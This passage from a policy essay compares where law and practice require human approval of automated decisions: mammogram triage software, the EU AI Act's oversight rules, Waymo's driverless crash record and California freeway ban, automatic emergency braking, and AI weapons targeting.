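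In this trial, the software not only gave advice but also decided, without a human, how many radiologists would read each mammogram. It scored every mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those with a score of 10 went to two radiologists. Most women's mammograms went to one. Nobody tested whether the software could safely decide that no radiologist would look at all. A trial in which software alone cleared the mammograms with the lowest scores would answer that question, and it would do more to change where the line is drawn than another comparison of radiologists with and without help.

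The law could still prevent AI from making medical decisions alone. American law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. The European Union's AI Act classes many medical systems as high-risk and requires makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. For medical systems, it doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, may be enough.

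The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses such as sorting emergency calls, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act exempts military systems, including the weapons for which people most often demand human oversight. Most of its requirements also don't apply directly to cars, which have their own safety rules.

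### Driverless cars

No one approves a driverless taxi's decisions as it drives. Cars run by Waymo, the largest American operator, can contact remote staff for advice in confusing situations, but the software still does the driving. Companies in the United States certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and states such as California decide through permits where driverless cars may operate. Regulators haven't set a crash rate that the software must beat.

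Waymo analyzed more than 270 million of its driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Waymo researchers explained the method in an earlier paper on 56.7 million miles. They compared the crashes that the company had reported to federal regulators with human crash rates based on police records from the same cities. They adjusted the human rates for where Waymo drives and for minor crashes that people never report to the police.

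Waymo has reason to choose a flattering comparison when it measures its own product, and the adjustment for unreported crashes leaves some room for that. But only a very large error could explain the result. Waymo had 18 injury crashes for every 100 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Even if the true human figure were only 75, Waymo's would still be 76% lower. The human benchmark does include drunk and distracted drivers, so a passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver gains less than the 82% reduction suggests.

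The figures are much less informative about deaths. The total distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes that no one dies over that distance. People have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit several stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. It would be unfair to blame the software for that death, but a fair comparison can leave out crashes that someone else caused only if the human figures leave them out too.

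On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways. Several of its cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix.

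With this ban, California drew the line by setting, as Wood recommends for weapons. Despite the 82% reduction, Waymo's published method gave little support for claims about freeways, because the earlier paper covered only surface streets. Driving into a construction closure is also an error that every copy of the software may repeat, and at freeway speeds a single crash can kill several people. But if Waymo's cars are also safer on freeways, the ban may cause injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. California has good reason to move the line back once Waymo can show that the cars handle closures and publishes separate crash figures for freeways.

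In 2024, the US road safety agency required nearly all new cars to have automatic emergency braking from September 2029, and estimated that this would save at least 360 lives a year. The rule does not require the driver to confirm that a pedestrian is there before the car brakes. In tests, the car must brake for vehicles and pedestrians, and must not brake hard when there is nothing to hit.

### Why a car may brake alone but a strike may need approval

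Stakes alone don't decide where a human must approve, because braking and attacking a person are treated differently even though both can be life-and-death decisions. The table compares them with other decisions on a few differences that may matter.

| Decision | Does a person approve each one? | Is there time to ask? | Did those at risk agree? | Is the aim to kill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | No | No | Pedestrians did not | No |
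| Driving a robotaxi | No | Sometimes | Passengers only | No |
| Shock from an implanted defibrillator | No | No | Yes | No |
| Eye screening with LumineticsCore | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recall after a mammogram | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shooting down a missile | Often not | Rarely | No | No |
| Attacking a person | Disputed | Sometimes | No | Usually |

Consent can't explain where the line is drawn, because pedestrians never agreed to share the road with Waymo. Time explains only part of it. No one could approve each braking decision or each shot at an incoming missile, but a doctor has plenty of time to look at a photograph of an eye. Attacking a person differs from the other cases only in the last column, and this is probably the moral difference that matters most. Fewer errors are nearly all anyone could want from a car, but a correct strike still kills someone, and it is fair to ask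 whether that death is necessary even if the target is lawful.

That justifies requiring more before an AI kills someone than before it brakes a car. But when a soldier has no time to judge and no information of his own, strict limits on where and when the weapon can be used, and on what kinds of target, would probably protect more people than having him approve the strike on a screen.

Decisions in driving and warfare are also rushed for different reasons. A car can't postpone its decision about a child who has run into the road, but an army can often postpone an attack. When a commander argues that she had no time to ask anyone, it is therefore worth finding out whether the enemy's actions or her own plan caused the rush. Critics raised the problem of pace at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics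 warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

The influence of habit is easiest to see in medicine. Eye screening and mammography have the same answers in the table except on approval. A missed cancer is more dangerous than a year's delay in treating an eye disease, which explains some of the caution. But when the software arrived, radiologists were already reading mammograms and the law had given them that job, whereas many people with diabetes had nobody to examine their eyes. A health service designed from scratch would be unlikely to require a doctor for every mammogram and none for eye screening without first comparing how well each arrangement works.

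Liability for errors also differs across the three fields. The American Medical Association wants developers of autonomous medical AI to accept liability for its errors, and the maker of LumineticsCore has agreed to do so. A pedestrian injured by a Waymo car can sue a company that can afford to pay. These companies therefore have a financial reason to prevent errors even though nobody approves each decision. A civilian injured by a foreign army usually can't sue anyone, least of all the company that wrote the targeting software. This gap may be part of why people demand a human in the loop in war, since they want someone to be accountable for a strike. Armies could address it more directly by recording what each weapon detected, giving independent investigators access to the records, and compensating families without requiring them to prove who was at fault.
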